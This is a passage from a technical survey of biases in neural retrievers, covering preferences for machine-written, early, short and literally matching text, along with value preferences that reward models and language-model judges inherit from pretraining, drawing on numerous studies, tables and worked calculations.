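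The remaining five retrievers fit this account less well. They are general-purpose embedding models, which train on retrieval alongside tasks such as clustering and classification. Huang and colleagues say that these models show no consistent preference, which is true of the group but not of every member. GTE, from Alibaba, favours machine text on 13 of the 14 datasets, averaging −0.07. BCE, from NetEase Youdao, favours human text on 12, averaging +0.20. The two studies' results also differ for fully trained E5, which favours machine text on NQ320K in Xion and Nejdl's test but human text on Natural Questions in Huang and colleagues' test (+0.153). The studies used different measures, different versions of the collection and perhaps different releases of E5.

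Length might explain part of the preference, because the machine versions in *Cocktail* are mostly shorter than the originals. Huang and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5, to generate versions that were 3 to 45 per cent longer than the human text. The supervised retrievers' preference for machine text often shrank, but it remained in 64 of 70 combinations. Since the model changed along with the length, this test doesn't show exactly how much length contributes.

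### How relevant passages differ from the rest

To explain why training on human-written data would lead retrievers to favour machine text, Huang and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages marked relevant to at least one training query with all the other passages. The relevant passages had lower perplexity under Llama 3, by 0.21 standard deviations. Machine rewrites had lower perplexity than their human originals, by 0.27 standard deviations. The relevant passages and the rewrites also used slightly rarer words than the texts they were compared with.

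These differences are modest. If perplexity followed a normal distribution in both groups, a randomly chosen relevant passage would be more predictable than a randomly chosen other passage about 56 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues also found that relevant passages had lower perplexity in the other collections where they could make the comparison. They suggest that relevant passages tend to come from the main text of edited pages, while the rest of the collection includes forum posts, boilerplate and fragments.

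The artifact proposition requires a comparison that holds meaning equal, and this one doesn't. Perplexity also correlates only weakly with retrievers' scores. Huang and colleagues treat perplexity as one example of what might distinguish relevant passages, and look for a broader difference in the vectors.

Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors of relevant passages in MS MARCO and subtracted the average for hard negatives found by BM25, which gives a direction from negatives to positives. To get a direction from human to machine text, they subtracted each human passage's vector from that of its machine version and averaged the results. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions rarely exceeds 0.11. The cosine between these two directions exceeded 0.11 on most datasets but was near or below it on a few. Because retriever vectors aren't spread evenly in all directions, they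 also swapped the human and machine labels at random within pairs. In 1,000 such trials, the average alignment never reached the value found with the correct labels.

So in these retrievers, rewriting a passage by machine tends to move its vector in the direction from irrelevant passages to relevant ones. The tendency is weak for single passages. In one collection, Huang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.15 between the shifts from individual rewrites and the overall direction. A shift with that cosine has only about 2 per cent of its squared length along the direction. One passage had a cosine of −0.22, so its rewrite moved it the opposite way.

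### Changing where the negatives come from

In the most informative experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MS MARCO with negatives from different sources and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could. Hard negatives are mostly passages that no editor marked as relevant, whereas in-batch negatives are relevant passages for other queries. If retrievers learn the difference between marked and unmarked passages, hard negatives should produce more source bias than in-batch negatives.

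| Negatives | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| In-batch plus one hard negative | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| One hard negative only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| Hard negative from other queries' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The top three rows match the prediction, and their order was the same with three random seeds. But hard negatives also make the task harder, which might have caused the change. The last row addresses much of that objection. BM25 still selected the best-matching wrong passage, but only from passages marked relevant to other queries, and the bias was as weak as with in-batch negatives.

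This is the best evidence for the label account because every run starts from the same backbone, yet the preference changes by a factor of four. The control is imperfect because a smaller pool contains fewer close matches, so the hard negatives in the last row were probably easier than the usual ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the negatives can also change their difficulty, their topics and how many are actually good answers. The retrievers with little bias were also slightly less accurate.

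Some preference for machine text also remained on TREC-COVID, where the account predicts almost none. ΔNDSR@5 was −0.182 with in-batch negatives and −0.158 in the control. A difference between marked and unmarked passages can't explain those figures. Possible causes include length, since *Cocktail*'s rewrites of TREC-COVID are shorter than the originals, and a preference left over from pretraining.

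The effect isn't specific to MS MARCO. A version of DPR trained only on Natural Questions favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, averaging −0.263, more than twice the average of any of the five supervised retrievers above. Its preference was weakest on the five datasets made from Wikipedia, the source of its training passages, and strongest on FiQA, a financial question-answering dataset (−0.631). Perhaps DPR learned to favour encyclopedic text, and rewriting adds more of that style to a forum post than to a Wikipedia article, which already has it.

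DPR's result is the opposite of what Xion and Nejdl found after training on human NQ320K passages. DPR may have learned from its hard negatives to distinguish relevant passages from the rest. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers may also have preferred human text because they were familiar with particular passages, in which case the preference would not appear on other collections.

### Removing one direction from the vectors

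Huang and colleagues' other intervention needs no retraining. Let $n$ be the average human-to-machine direction, scaled to length one. They replace each document vector $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v\cdot n)\,n ,$$

which deletes the part of the vector that lies along $n$ and leaves the rest alone.

For example, let $n = (0.6, 0.8)$, let the query be $(1, 0.5)$, and let a human passage have the vector $(2, 1)$. Its score is 2.5. If rewriting moves the passage exactly along $n$, to $(2.3, 1.4)$, the machine version scores 3.0 and ranks higher. Now remove each vector's component along $n$. The human vector has $v\cdot n = 2$, so it becomes $(2,1) - 2\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. The machine vector has $v\cdot n = 2.5$ and becomes the same vector, so both versions score 0.5.

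Real rewrites also move in other directions. If the machine version were at $(2.5, 1.2)$ instead, it would score 3.1, 0.6 more than the human version. The projection moves it to $(1.024, -0.768)$, where it scores 0.64, still 0.14 more than the projected human version. Deleting any direction, including $n$, can help only if queries also have a component along it. The projection leaves only one dimension to rank by in this two-dimensional example, but would leave 767 in a 768-dimensional space.

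For each dataset, Huang and colleagues estimated $n$ from 1,100 pairs of passages in the other collections. Across five datasets, the correction reduced the average bias to 10 per cent of its original size for ANCE, 48 per cent for RetroMAE, 52 per cent for coCondenser, 65 per cent for TAS-B and 67 per cent for DRAGON. On SciFact it overshot, turning ANCE's slight preference for machine text (−0.025) into a larger one for human text (+0.095). When Qwen3 wrote the machine versions, the correction still reduced the bias in 23 of 25 cases. In the 25 cases with Llama 2's rewrites, it left 51 per cent of the bias, while CDC, the correction based on perplexity, left 65 per cent.

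Huang and colleagues take this as support for their mechanism, but it has the same weakness as CDC. They estimated $n$ from human and machine texts, so deleting $n$ removes a sign of machine authorship regardless of why retrievers respond to it. The deletion does show that a retriever's scores depend on $n$, which the alignment of the two directions could not show. A more direct test of the label account would delete the direction from negatives to positives, which requires no machine text to estimate, and measure how much of the bias that removes.

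### Relevance priors and the findability gap

If labels teach retrievers what relevant passages generally look like, the effect should also appear among human documents. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, looked for it there. They call the probability that a document is relevant, judged from the document alone, its relevance prior. To estimate it, they trained a linear classifier on a retriever's document vectors to separate documents labelled relevant from hard negatives. They also measured how easy each document is to find. For a document $d$ that is relevant to the queries in $Q_d$, its findability is

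$$F(d) = \frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{q\in Q_d}\frac{1}{\text{rank of } d \text{ for } q} ,$$

where a rank below 100th counts as zero. A document that ranks first for one of its queries and fourth for the other has a findability of 0.625.

They first tested an artificial case, training small retrievers on 1,000 questions with answers from the Stack Exchange forums. They put a meaningless marker, an X in square brackets, in front of 90 per cent of the relevant answers and 10 per cent of the others. In the test, half of the relevant answers had the marker. The retrievers ranked relevant answers lower when they lacked it, but BM25 and retrievers trained with the marker split evenly did not. Pretraining gave these models no reason to favour the marker, so the labels must have created the preference.

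For the real case, they used BGE, a retriever built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral. This is a different, larger model than the BGE that Huang and colleagues tested. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random relevant document above a random unjudged one, was about 0.93 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset built on Wikipedia, 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.62 on MS MARCO. On SciFact, the classifier did no better than guessing. Estimates from three retrievers with overlapping training data were moderately correlated (0.49 to 0.69).

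All three neural retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents with a low prior on most datasets, while BM25 showed no consistent pattern. To rule out other explanations, Valentini and colleagues matched 1,000 high-prior Wikipedia paragraphs with low-prior ones similar on ten features, including length, position in the article and perplexity under Mistral. GPT-4.1 mini wrote four queries for each paragraph. The neural retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs much more easily, and the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. Since perplexity was one of the matched features, the learned prior must involve more than predictability.

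The generated queries are a weak point because they can be too vague. For a paragraph about a commercial building in a small Iowa town, one query was how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters, which hundreds of documents could answer. If vague queries hurt retrieval more for obscure subjects than for well-known ones, they could create part of the gap.

Valentini and colleagues had a language model describe how high-prior and low-prior documents differ, then tested whether another model could use the description to sort new documents. On Wikipedia, high-prior paragraphs were complete explanations, while low-prior ones were fragments with isolated facts, and the second model sorted them with 78 per cent accuracy. Theoretical Stack Exchange answers had higher priors than step-by-step instructions. High-prior web pages were clean and educational, while low-prior ones were badly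 formatted or commercial. The study didn't test machine-written text, but a language model asked to rewrite a passage often produces text closer to a tidy explanation. Source bias may therefore be one case of a broader preference for text that resembles what annotators mark as relevant.

Some of that preference is useful, because badly formatted sales pages rarely answer questions. But practical guides and paragraphs from the middle of an article seem to have low priors because annotators rarely had occasion to label them.

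### What pretraining may still supply

The inheritance account is compatible with most of these results. Pretraining may supply the feature, while labels determine whether the retriever favors or penalizes it. A retriever can learn to associate polish with relevance from a few hundred thousand examples, partly because its backbone already represents polish.

Valentini and colleagues provide some direct support for this. The same classifier did worse when trained on vectors from plain Mistral than on vectors from BGE on eight of ten datasets, and clearly worse on five. But they conclude that "some of the signal is already present in the pre-trained backbone". The earlier linear probe also suggests this, since it separated relevant passages from hard negatives at least as well with plain BERT as with DPR. So a model can represent what relevant passages have in common before any retrieval training,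 and fine-tuning may mainly make the score depend on it.

The results fit less well with the stronger claim that pretraining supplies the preference itself. Contriever's preference reversed, and three retrievers with different starting preferences ended with similar ones. The five supervised retrievers also have similar averages, from −0.099 to −0.115, despite differences in their pretraining. Their values vary much more on individual datasets. On FEVER, ANCE is at −0.200 and RetroMAE at −0.010, although both were trained on MS MARCO. Something besides the labels must cause differences this large, such as the backbone, the choice of negatives or another part of the training.

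E5 and AugTriever had some of their strongest preferences for machine text before any relevance supervision, so unsupervised retrievers aren't neutral either. Xion and Nejdl plausibly attribute differences in these preferences to the unsupervised training methods and data, but neither they nor Huang and colleagues tested plain BERT as a retriever. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of a preference came from the backbone and how much from unsupervised contrastive training.

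Both papers on source bias make stronger claims in their abstracts than their experiments support. Xion and Nejdl call the bias "a training-induced phenomenon rather than an inherent property of dense retrievers". In the abstract of *Data, Not Model*, Huang and colleagues trace it to the datasets "rather than the models themselves", but in their limitations section they call relevance supervision "a plausible contributor to source bias, rather than its sole cause". Valentini and colleagues say of their results on real benchmarks, "we do not establish a causal link", and they can't separate the effect of retrieval labels from that of the other data BGE was trained on.

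Huang and colleagues found the alignment between their two directions in retrievers that had already learned to separate positives from negatives. Computing the same two directions in plain BERT would be easy and would help to settle what pretraining supplies. If they already align there, fine-tuning on relevance labels only used a resemblance between relevant passages and machine text that pretraining had created. If the alignment appears only after fine-tuning, the labels did more to create the preference.

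## Preferences for early, short and literally matching text

Source bias is hard to trace partly because nobody can make a passage more predictable without changing its words. Other preferences raise the same question about backbones and training data but are easier to test. Many retrievers score a document higher if the answer comes near the beginning, if the document is short, if it repeats the name in the query, or if it spells that name exactly the same way. To test the preference for early answers, for example, an experimenter can move a sentence from the start of a document to the end without changing its wording.

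### Changing one property at a time

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested six retrievers with Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns the subject and the relation into a query, such as "When was Seyhun born?", and the object is the answer. The annotations identify the sentences that mention the subject or the answer, so Fayyaz and colleagues could build pairs of documents that both contain the answer and differ in one respect:

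| Preference | Document that scored higher | Document that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Early evidence | Sentence with the answer, then neutral sentences | The same sentences, with the answer last |
| Short documents | Sentence with the answer alone | The same sentence, then the rest of the passage |
| Repeated names | Sentence with the answer, plus two that name the subject | Sentence with the answer, plus two that don't |
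| Literal matches | Subject's name as in the query | Another name for the same subject |

The paired t-statistic reported for each effect is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. It grows with the number of pairs, so dividing it by the square root of that number (250 in each test) gives a better idea of the effect's size. When the query used the shorter name, documents with that name scored higher, with a t of 14.4 in the MS MARCO version of Contriever and 16.6 in Dragon+, or about 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations. When the query used the longer name, documents with the longer name scored higher, with a t of 21 in both, so these retrievers don't simply favor short names. The preferences for short documents and early evidence were also strong, but the preference for repeated names was weaker.

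Part of the preference for short documents follows from pooling. Suppose a retriever averages the token vectors of a 100-token document. The 20 tokens in the sentence with the answer each have a dot product of 2 with the query, and the other 80 each have 0.5. The sentence alone scores 2, while the whole document scores $(20\times 2 + 80\times 0.5)/100 = 0.8$. The retriever doesn't have to learn this preference from pretraining or relevance labels. But an average doesn't depend on token order, so a preference for early evidence has to come from the token vectors.

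### Several preferences against the right answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested the preferences together, using pairs of documents. One document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence about the subject that didn't contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. Unsupervised Contriever scored the document with the answer higher in 0.4 per cent of pairs. The figure was 0.8 per cent for Contriever trained on MS MARCO, 1.2 per cent for Dragon+, and 8.0 per cent for the best retriever tested, the 8-billion-parameter ReasonIR.

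Few real pages look like either document in the test. The one with the answer is mostly about something else, so a retriever that scores overall topic has some reason to rank it lower. When Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 ordinary retrieval errors, they found that long documents were a problem in 33 and position in only two. The test still shows that a retriever can fail this badly without being trained on relevance labels, and such training may even help it recognise answers. When two documents both opened with a sentence about the subject but only one held the answer, unsupervised Contriever tended to score the wrong one higher, while the Dragon models clearly scored the right one higher.

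The failure can also make a chatbot's answers less accurate. When the researchers added a false answer to the misleading document, all five retrievers with relevance supervision ranked it above the document with the true answer in every pair, and GPT-4o models given the misleading document answered less accurately than with no document. Rewriting the query can change how well names match but doesn't change a document's vector. *Masking or Mitigating?* reports that having a language model rewrite the query reduced such biases by 54 per cent overall, but failed when several of them combined.

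### When position bias appears in training

The preference for early evidence is the best studied of the four. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped 92,749 questions from SQuAD by where the answer starts in the passage. SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions with the passages in front of them. NDCG@10 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was 85.2 when the answer started in the first 100 characters and 71.1 when it started after the 500th. For gte-Qwen2-7B, which is built on a left-to-right model, it fell from 85.1 to 77.8, while for BM25 it rose from 76.6 to 79.5. Cross-encoders were about as accurate on late answers as on early ones, so the problem seems to come from compressing a document before the query is available.

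Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, were the first to follow this bias through the stages of training. They adapted T5, Google's encoder-decoder model, to read 2,048 tokens and trained it further on 8 billion tokens of MS MARCO web documents by having it fill in hidden spans. They then gave it unsupervised contrastive training on random spans, as in Contriever, and finally fine-tuned it on MS MARCO's relevance labels.

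After the language-modelling stage, the model filled in hidden spans about equally well in all ten parts of a document, and the document's vector was about equally similar to each part's vector. After unsupervised contrastive training, the similarity fell from the first part to the last, whether the researchers pooled through the decoder or averaged the tokens. After fine-tuning on labels, moving the relevant passage to the start of its document improved retrieval and moving it anywhere else made retrieval worse, a gap that widened with more fine-tuning.

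In this model, position bias appeared during contrastive training, before the model saw any relevance labels. The flat profile before contrastive training doesn't by itself rule out earlier bias, because a model that hasn't learned to summarise text may give similar vectors to all kinds of text. The test on hidden spans avoids this problem, and it also showed no bias.

It is less clear why contrastive training produced the bias, since the spans came from random places. Coelho and colleagues suggest that web documents, like news stories, tend to put their most representative content first. A simpler possible cause is the length of the spans, which covered at most half of the input and so gave the model little training at this stage on texts as long as the whole documents in the test.

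Labels can strengthen the bias because MS MARCO's answers tend to come early. In 75,000 of its documents, the relevant passage starts a median of 746 characters in. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) found that answers also skew early within MS MARCO's short passages but are spread more evenly in SQuAD.

### What the architecture might contribute

A transformer can treat positions unequally even before training. Suppose three tokens in a left-to-right model each attend equally to themselves and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token's vector draws a third of its content from each token. After two layers, the shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because the second and third tokens' vectors already contain content from the first. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an attention-only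 network, the first token's share approaches 1 as layers are added.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention step unchanged. If each layer keeps half of the old vector, the three shares become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, with the middle token lowest. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this U shape for any depth and measures it in a 24-layer Qwen2 with random weights. The pretrained Qwen2 has the same broad shape. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also accounts for residual connections. Its predictions had about 85 per cent less error than those of an attention-only theory across 30 combinations of model and dataset.

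This could help explain why retrievers built on left-to-right models favour early text. The last token is often only an end marker, and among the other tokens, earlier ones have more influence than later ones. It can't be the general cause, because BERT-style retrievers, which attend in both directions, also have the bias. Chowdhury also doesn't claim that this kind of influence measures retrieval accuracy. In small-scale experiments by Wu and colleagues, the U shape appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last positions.

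The main proposed explanation for the preference for early text in BERT-style models involves the marker token whose vector represents the document. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined Wikipedia articles into longer documents in every possible order and encoded them with mGTE, which uses such a token. The document's vector was usually much more similar to the first article's vector than to the others. The marker token also attended more to the first 128 tokens than to any later block of that size. Forcing it to attend equally to all blocks, without retraining the model, reduced the bias.

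That is good evidence that attention carries the bias in mGTE, but it doesn't explain why the attention is uneven. Jina-v3, which averages all its tokens, has the bias as well. The bias in mGTE also varies greatly by language. In documents made of three articles, average similarity fell from 0.75 for the first article to 0.70 for the second in English, and from 0.94 to 0.43 in German. The network is the same for both languages, so much of the difference probably comes from what it learned. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) likewise found that eight models overweighted the beginning regardless of how they encode position.

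### Eight backbones and four training sets

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested the role of data directly by controlling where the evidence lies. They divided Wikipedia articles into equal thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write queries that could be answered from only one of the thirds. They kept a query only if three cross-encoders all scored the intended third at least 0.3 above each of the other two, which left 481,236 of about 2.9 million candidates. In a separate check, a language model judged that 90 per cent of the remaining queries had their answer only in the intended third.

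They drew four training sets from this pool, matched for document length and with about 41,000 examples each. One set had evidence only from the beginning of the document, one only from the middle and one only from the end, while the fourth mixed the three evenly. They fine-tuned eight language models on each set, for 32 runs in total, using InfoNCE and in-batch negatives of similar length. None of the models had previously been trained for retrieval. Four were encoders (BERT, Longformer and two sizes of ModernBERT) and four were left-to-right decoders (GPT-2, BLOOM, Qwen3 and a TinyLlama with no position encoding).

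Training with InfoNCE can produce a position preference even without hard negatives. Let a document's vector be $e_d = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$, where $v_i$ represents the $i$-th third of the text and the weights $a_i$ add up to 1. If the query matches only the beginning, with $q\cdot v_1 = 1$ and every other product zero, the positive scores $a_1$ and the negatives score 0. Training therefore raises $a_1$ at the expense of the other weights. If queries match each third equally often, equal weights give the lowest loss. In-batch negatives can thus influence which part of every document a retriever represents, although they can't easily create a preference between whole documents, such as source bias.

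All eight backbones followed the data. When the answer was in the first 100 characters of a SQuAD passage, Qwen3 had an NDCG@10 of 0.672 after training on early evidence and 0.415 after training on late evidence. For answers after the 500th character, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. The next table gives each model's position sensitivity on these questions, which is one minus the ratio of its worst score to its best across six answer positions:

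| Backbone | Beginning | Middle | End | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2 | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3 | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

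For each backbone, training on balanced data cut sensitivity by 57 to 87 per cent compared with the most harmful of the three skewed training sets, and by 39 to 76 per cent compared with the least harmful. The balanced version also had the highest average accuracy for five backbones and was within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

Ordinary retrievers are much less sensitive to position than the skewed models. Sensitivity calculated from the scores in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* is 0.17 for text-embedding-3-large and 0.09 for gte-Qwen2-7B. It is 0.06 even for BM25, which ignores position, so some of the variation comes from the questions. Balancing a typical retriever's training data should therefore produce a smaller improvement than 57 to 87 per cent.

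Early and late parts of an article also differ in content, so Yu and colleagues moved the same evidence to different places within a document and left the rest unchanged. In two backbones, moving the evidence out of the favoured position lowered NDCG@10 by up to 38 points in the skewed models, but by less than one point in the balanced ones. They also fine-tuned BERT with its position encodings set to zero. The preference for early or late evidence disappeared, and the model could still retrieve. In the terms of the earlier account of shortcuts, zeroing the encodings removes the availability of position as a feature without changing its predictivity. Lovering and colleagues' study lacked this kind of intervention.

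### Tendencies that survive fine-tuning

To measure position bias before fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues compared each document's vector with the vectors of its ten parts. In both ModernBERT models, the document vector was slightly more similar to the start of the document. In BERT it was slightly more similar to both ends, and in Longformer and GPT-2 position made almost no difference. In BLOOM, TinyLlama and Qwen3, it was most similar to the last part, as expected when a model pools the last token, and nearly equally similar to the other nine. These results only partly fit the paper's claim that encoders mildly favour the start of a document and decoders the end.

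Fine-tuning could reverse these tendencies. Removing the last third of a document changed the untuned Qwen3's vector by 0.102, while removing the first third changed it by 0.014. After training on early evidence, removing the last third changed the vector by 0.029, and removing the first third changed it by 0.257.

Yu and colleagues still found some traces of the backbone after fine-tuning when they moved the evidence through ten positions in MS MARCO documents and measured the similarity between query and document. Five backbones closely followed the evidence positions in their training data. GPT-2's similarity was highest with the evidence at the very end, even after training on early or middle evidence. TinyLlama still peaked at the start after training on middle evidence. BERT peaked only slightly past the middle after training on late evidence, perhaps because it reads no more than 512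 tokens and never reaches the end of a long document. GPT-2's differences were all below 0.01, and in the SQuAD rankings all three models followed their training data, so these traces seem to have little effect on which document ranks first.

### What this experiment can settle

Yu and colleagues trained eight untuned backbones of several kinds on data that could push the positional preference in any direction, and included a balanced set to measure the preference that remained. They could therefore show that none of these backbones determines the direction of the preference. No study of source bias has used a comparable design. Xion and Nejdl's retrievers had already been through contrastive training, and Huang and colleagues varied the negatives for only one backbone.

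These experiments can't show why a particular released retriever favours early text, because the bias that Coelho and colleagues found appeared before any training on labelled data. The experiments also used synthetic queries and left out hard negatives. The result may not carry over to source bias. Language models are trained to predict words at every position, so pretraining does little to favour documents with early evidence. Language modelling does measure predictability directly, so a preference for predictable text might be harder to remove.

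### Why standard tests hide the problem

A test can reward position bias if its own evidence comes early. Yu and colleagues ran their 32 retrievers on three BEIR datasets and averaged NDCG@10 over the eight backbones:

| Dataset | Beginning | Middle | End | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |
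| Average | 0.393 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.345 |

On average, the retrievers trained on early evidence beat the balanced ones. Their advantage comes from FEVER and HotpotQA, where most of the evidence is near the beginning. The balanced retrievers do better on SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out. A preference for openings is a useful heuristic for searching a collection like FEVER, but it becomes a shortcut when the same retriever searches contracts or manuals, where the answer can be anywhere.

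Short test documents also hide the preference for early text. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 310 datasets that record where each answer lies and group documents by length, to separate difficulty with late evidence from difficulty with long documents. Most of the ten retrievers tested favoured early text, and more strongly in longer documents, though Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 favoured late text. Accuracy also fell with length. One multilingual retriever from Alibaba scored 61.3 on relevant documents of up to 512 tokens and 32.0 on those of more than 1,536. At that length, the retrievers' scores correlated poorly with their scores on MMTEB, a standard multilingual benchmark.

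## Inherited preferences in reward models and language-model judges

Models built from language models also score text outside search. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use that number to train chatbots. A language-model judge is a chatbot prompted in ordinary words to grade an answer or pick the better of two.

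If pretraining leaves preferences in retrievers, it should leave them in these models too. Reward models are the closer comparison, because they learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. If $r^+$ is the preferred answer's score and $r^-$ the other's, the usual loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+} + e^{r^-}} ,$$

which is InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1. An ideal reward model, like an ideal retriever, would therefore take its preferences from the labels alone.

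### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In a 2025 study, some of the same researchers had scored every token in the vocabulary this way. A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

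To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as success and ability) and communion (relationships, such as family and friendship). They asked the question in 54 ways, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups still had more communion than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 5 and 0 for Gemma and 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama.

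The backbones' own word probabilities split the same way, both in the chat versions and in the versions with pretraining only. To find the words on which two backbones differ most, Christian and colleagues gave each word the score

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p) ,$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The weight in front keeps out words that neither model would say. A word with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 scores −0.48, while one with probabilities of a billionth and a millionth scores only 0.000003, despite a much larger ratio. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

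This is decent evidence that the preference predates reward training. But with only two families of backbone, the direction of the preference would match half the time by chance. It also isn't clear how a word's probability would affect its reward, since the model computes the probability from the vector before the word and the reward from a vector produced after reading it.

### How much preference data it takes

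Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), using the same preference pairs and settings for both. On Skywork, a set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed for about the first third of training, but did not close.

Using a second dataset, they varied the amount of training data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data shrank the gap, but closing it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and their gap with the other two didn't close at 100,000 pairs. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training deliberately preserves the backbone's ability to generate text.

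These amounts are rough. Each comes from a single trained model per backbone, and because every run made two passes over its data, runs with more pairs also had more training steps (about 1,600 for the smallest set and 13,000 for the largest). The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the backbone's weights and trains a small number of added ones. Their learning rate was a twentieth of the one they used, also with LoRA, to make Gemma favour words about authority. Training all the weights, or using a higher learning rate, might have removed the preference with less data.

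There is also reason to expect this preference to last, since people's choices between two chatbot answers probably provide little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom. As in the earlier account of fading, a preference can survive if the training candidates hardly differ in the relevant trait.

### Why the backbone has to vary

Unlike this experiment, most experiments on source bias vary the data and keep the backbone fixed. Huang and colleagues changed the negatives for a single backbone, and Xion and Nejdl swapped human passages for machine-written ones while keeping each retriever's starting weights. Such experiments can show that data matter, but they can't rule out an effect of the backbone. Suppose adding hard negatives moves a BERT retriever's preference from −0.02 to −0.10 and a RoBERTa retriever's from −0.15 to −0.23. A study of BERT alone would correctly measure the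 effect of the negatives (0.08) but miss the larger effect of the backbone (0.13).

Comparing released retrievers doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone, because ANCE, TAS-B and coCondenser also differ in their negatives, teachers and extra pretraining. Huang and colleagues came closest to a fixed-data test when they fine-tuned SimCSE, Contriever and E5 on MS MARCO. The spread between the three models' average preferences fell from 0.190 to 0.041, so most of the initial difference faded, as it did between Llama and Gemma. But the three models had already been through different contrastive training, which could explain the remaining difference.

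Varying the backbone can't detect a preference that all the backbones share. This limitation matters more for source bias than for love and freedom because, as with the Ettin pairs, the backbones may all share a preference for predictable text. To detect such a preference, an experimenter would also need labels that don't reward predictability, much as Yu and colleagues used training data with evidence spread evenly through the document.

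### Judges and predictable text

For judges, researchers have tested predictability directly. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, define likelihood bias as a judge's tendency to overrate likely text and underrate unlikely text, compared with human raters. They measure it as the rank correlation between

$$\log P(\text{output}\mid\text{input, task}) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{judge's score} - \text{human score},$$

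after putting the two sets of scores on the same scale. A value of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the judge's excess generosity rises in step with likelihood.

They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) grade sentences written from structured data and, in a second task, corrections of grammatical errors. The bias was 0.38 and 0.43 for GPT-3.5 on the two tasks, and 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2. On the structured-data task, it was stronger for relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). That makes sense, since likely wording is part of fluency but shouldn't affect whether a sentence reports the right facts.

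OpenAI didn't provide GPT-3.5's likelihoods, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5's errors followed Llama 2's likelihoods more closely than Llama 2's own errors did. The judge's own familiarity with the text can't easily explain that, but a general preference for ordinary-looking text could. Length may also contribute, because the measure uses the probability of the whole output. If every token has a probability of 1/4, ten tokens have a log probability of −13.9 and twenty have −27.7, although the perplexity is 4 in both cases. A judge that only favoured short outputs would therefore seem to have likelihood bias.

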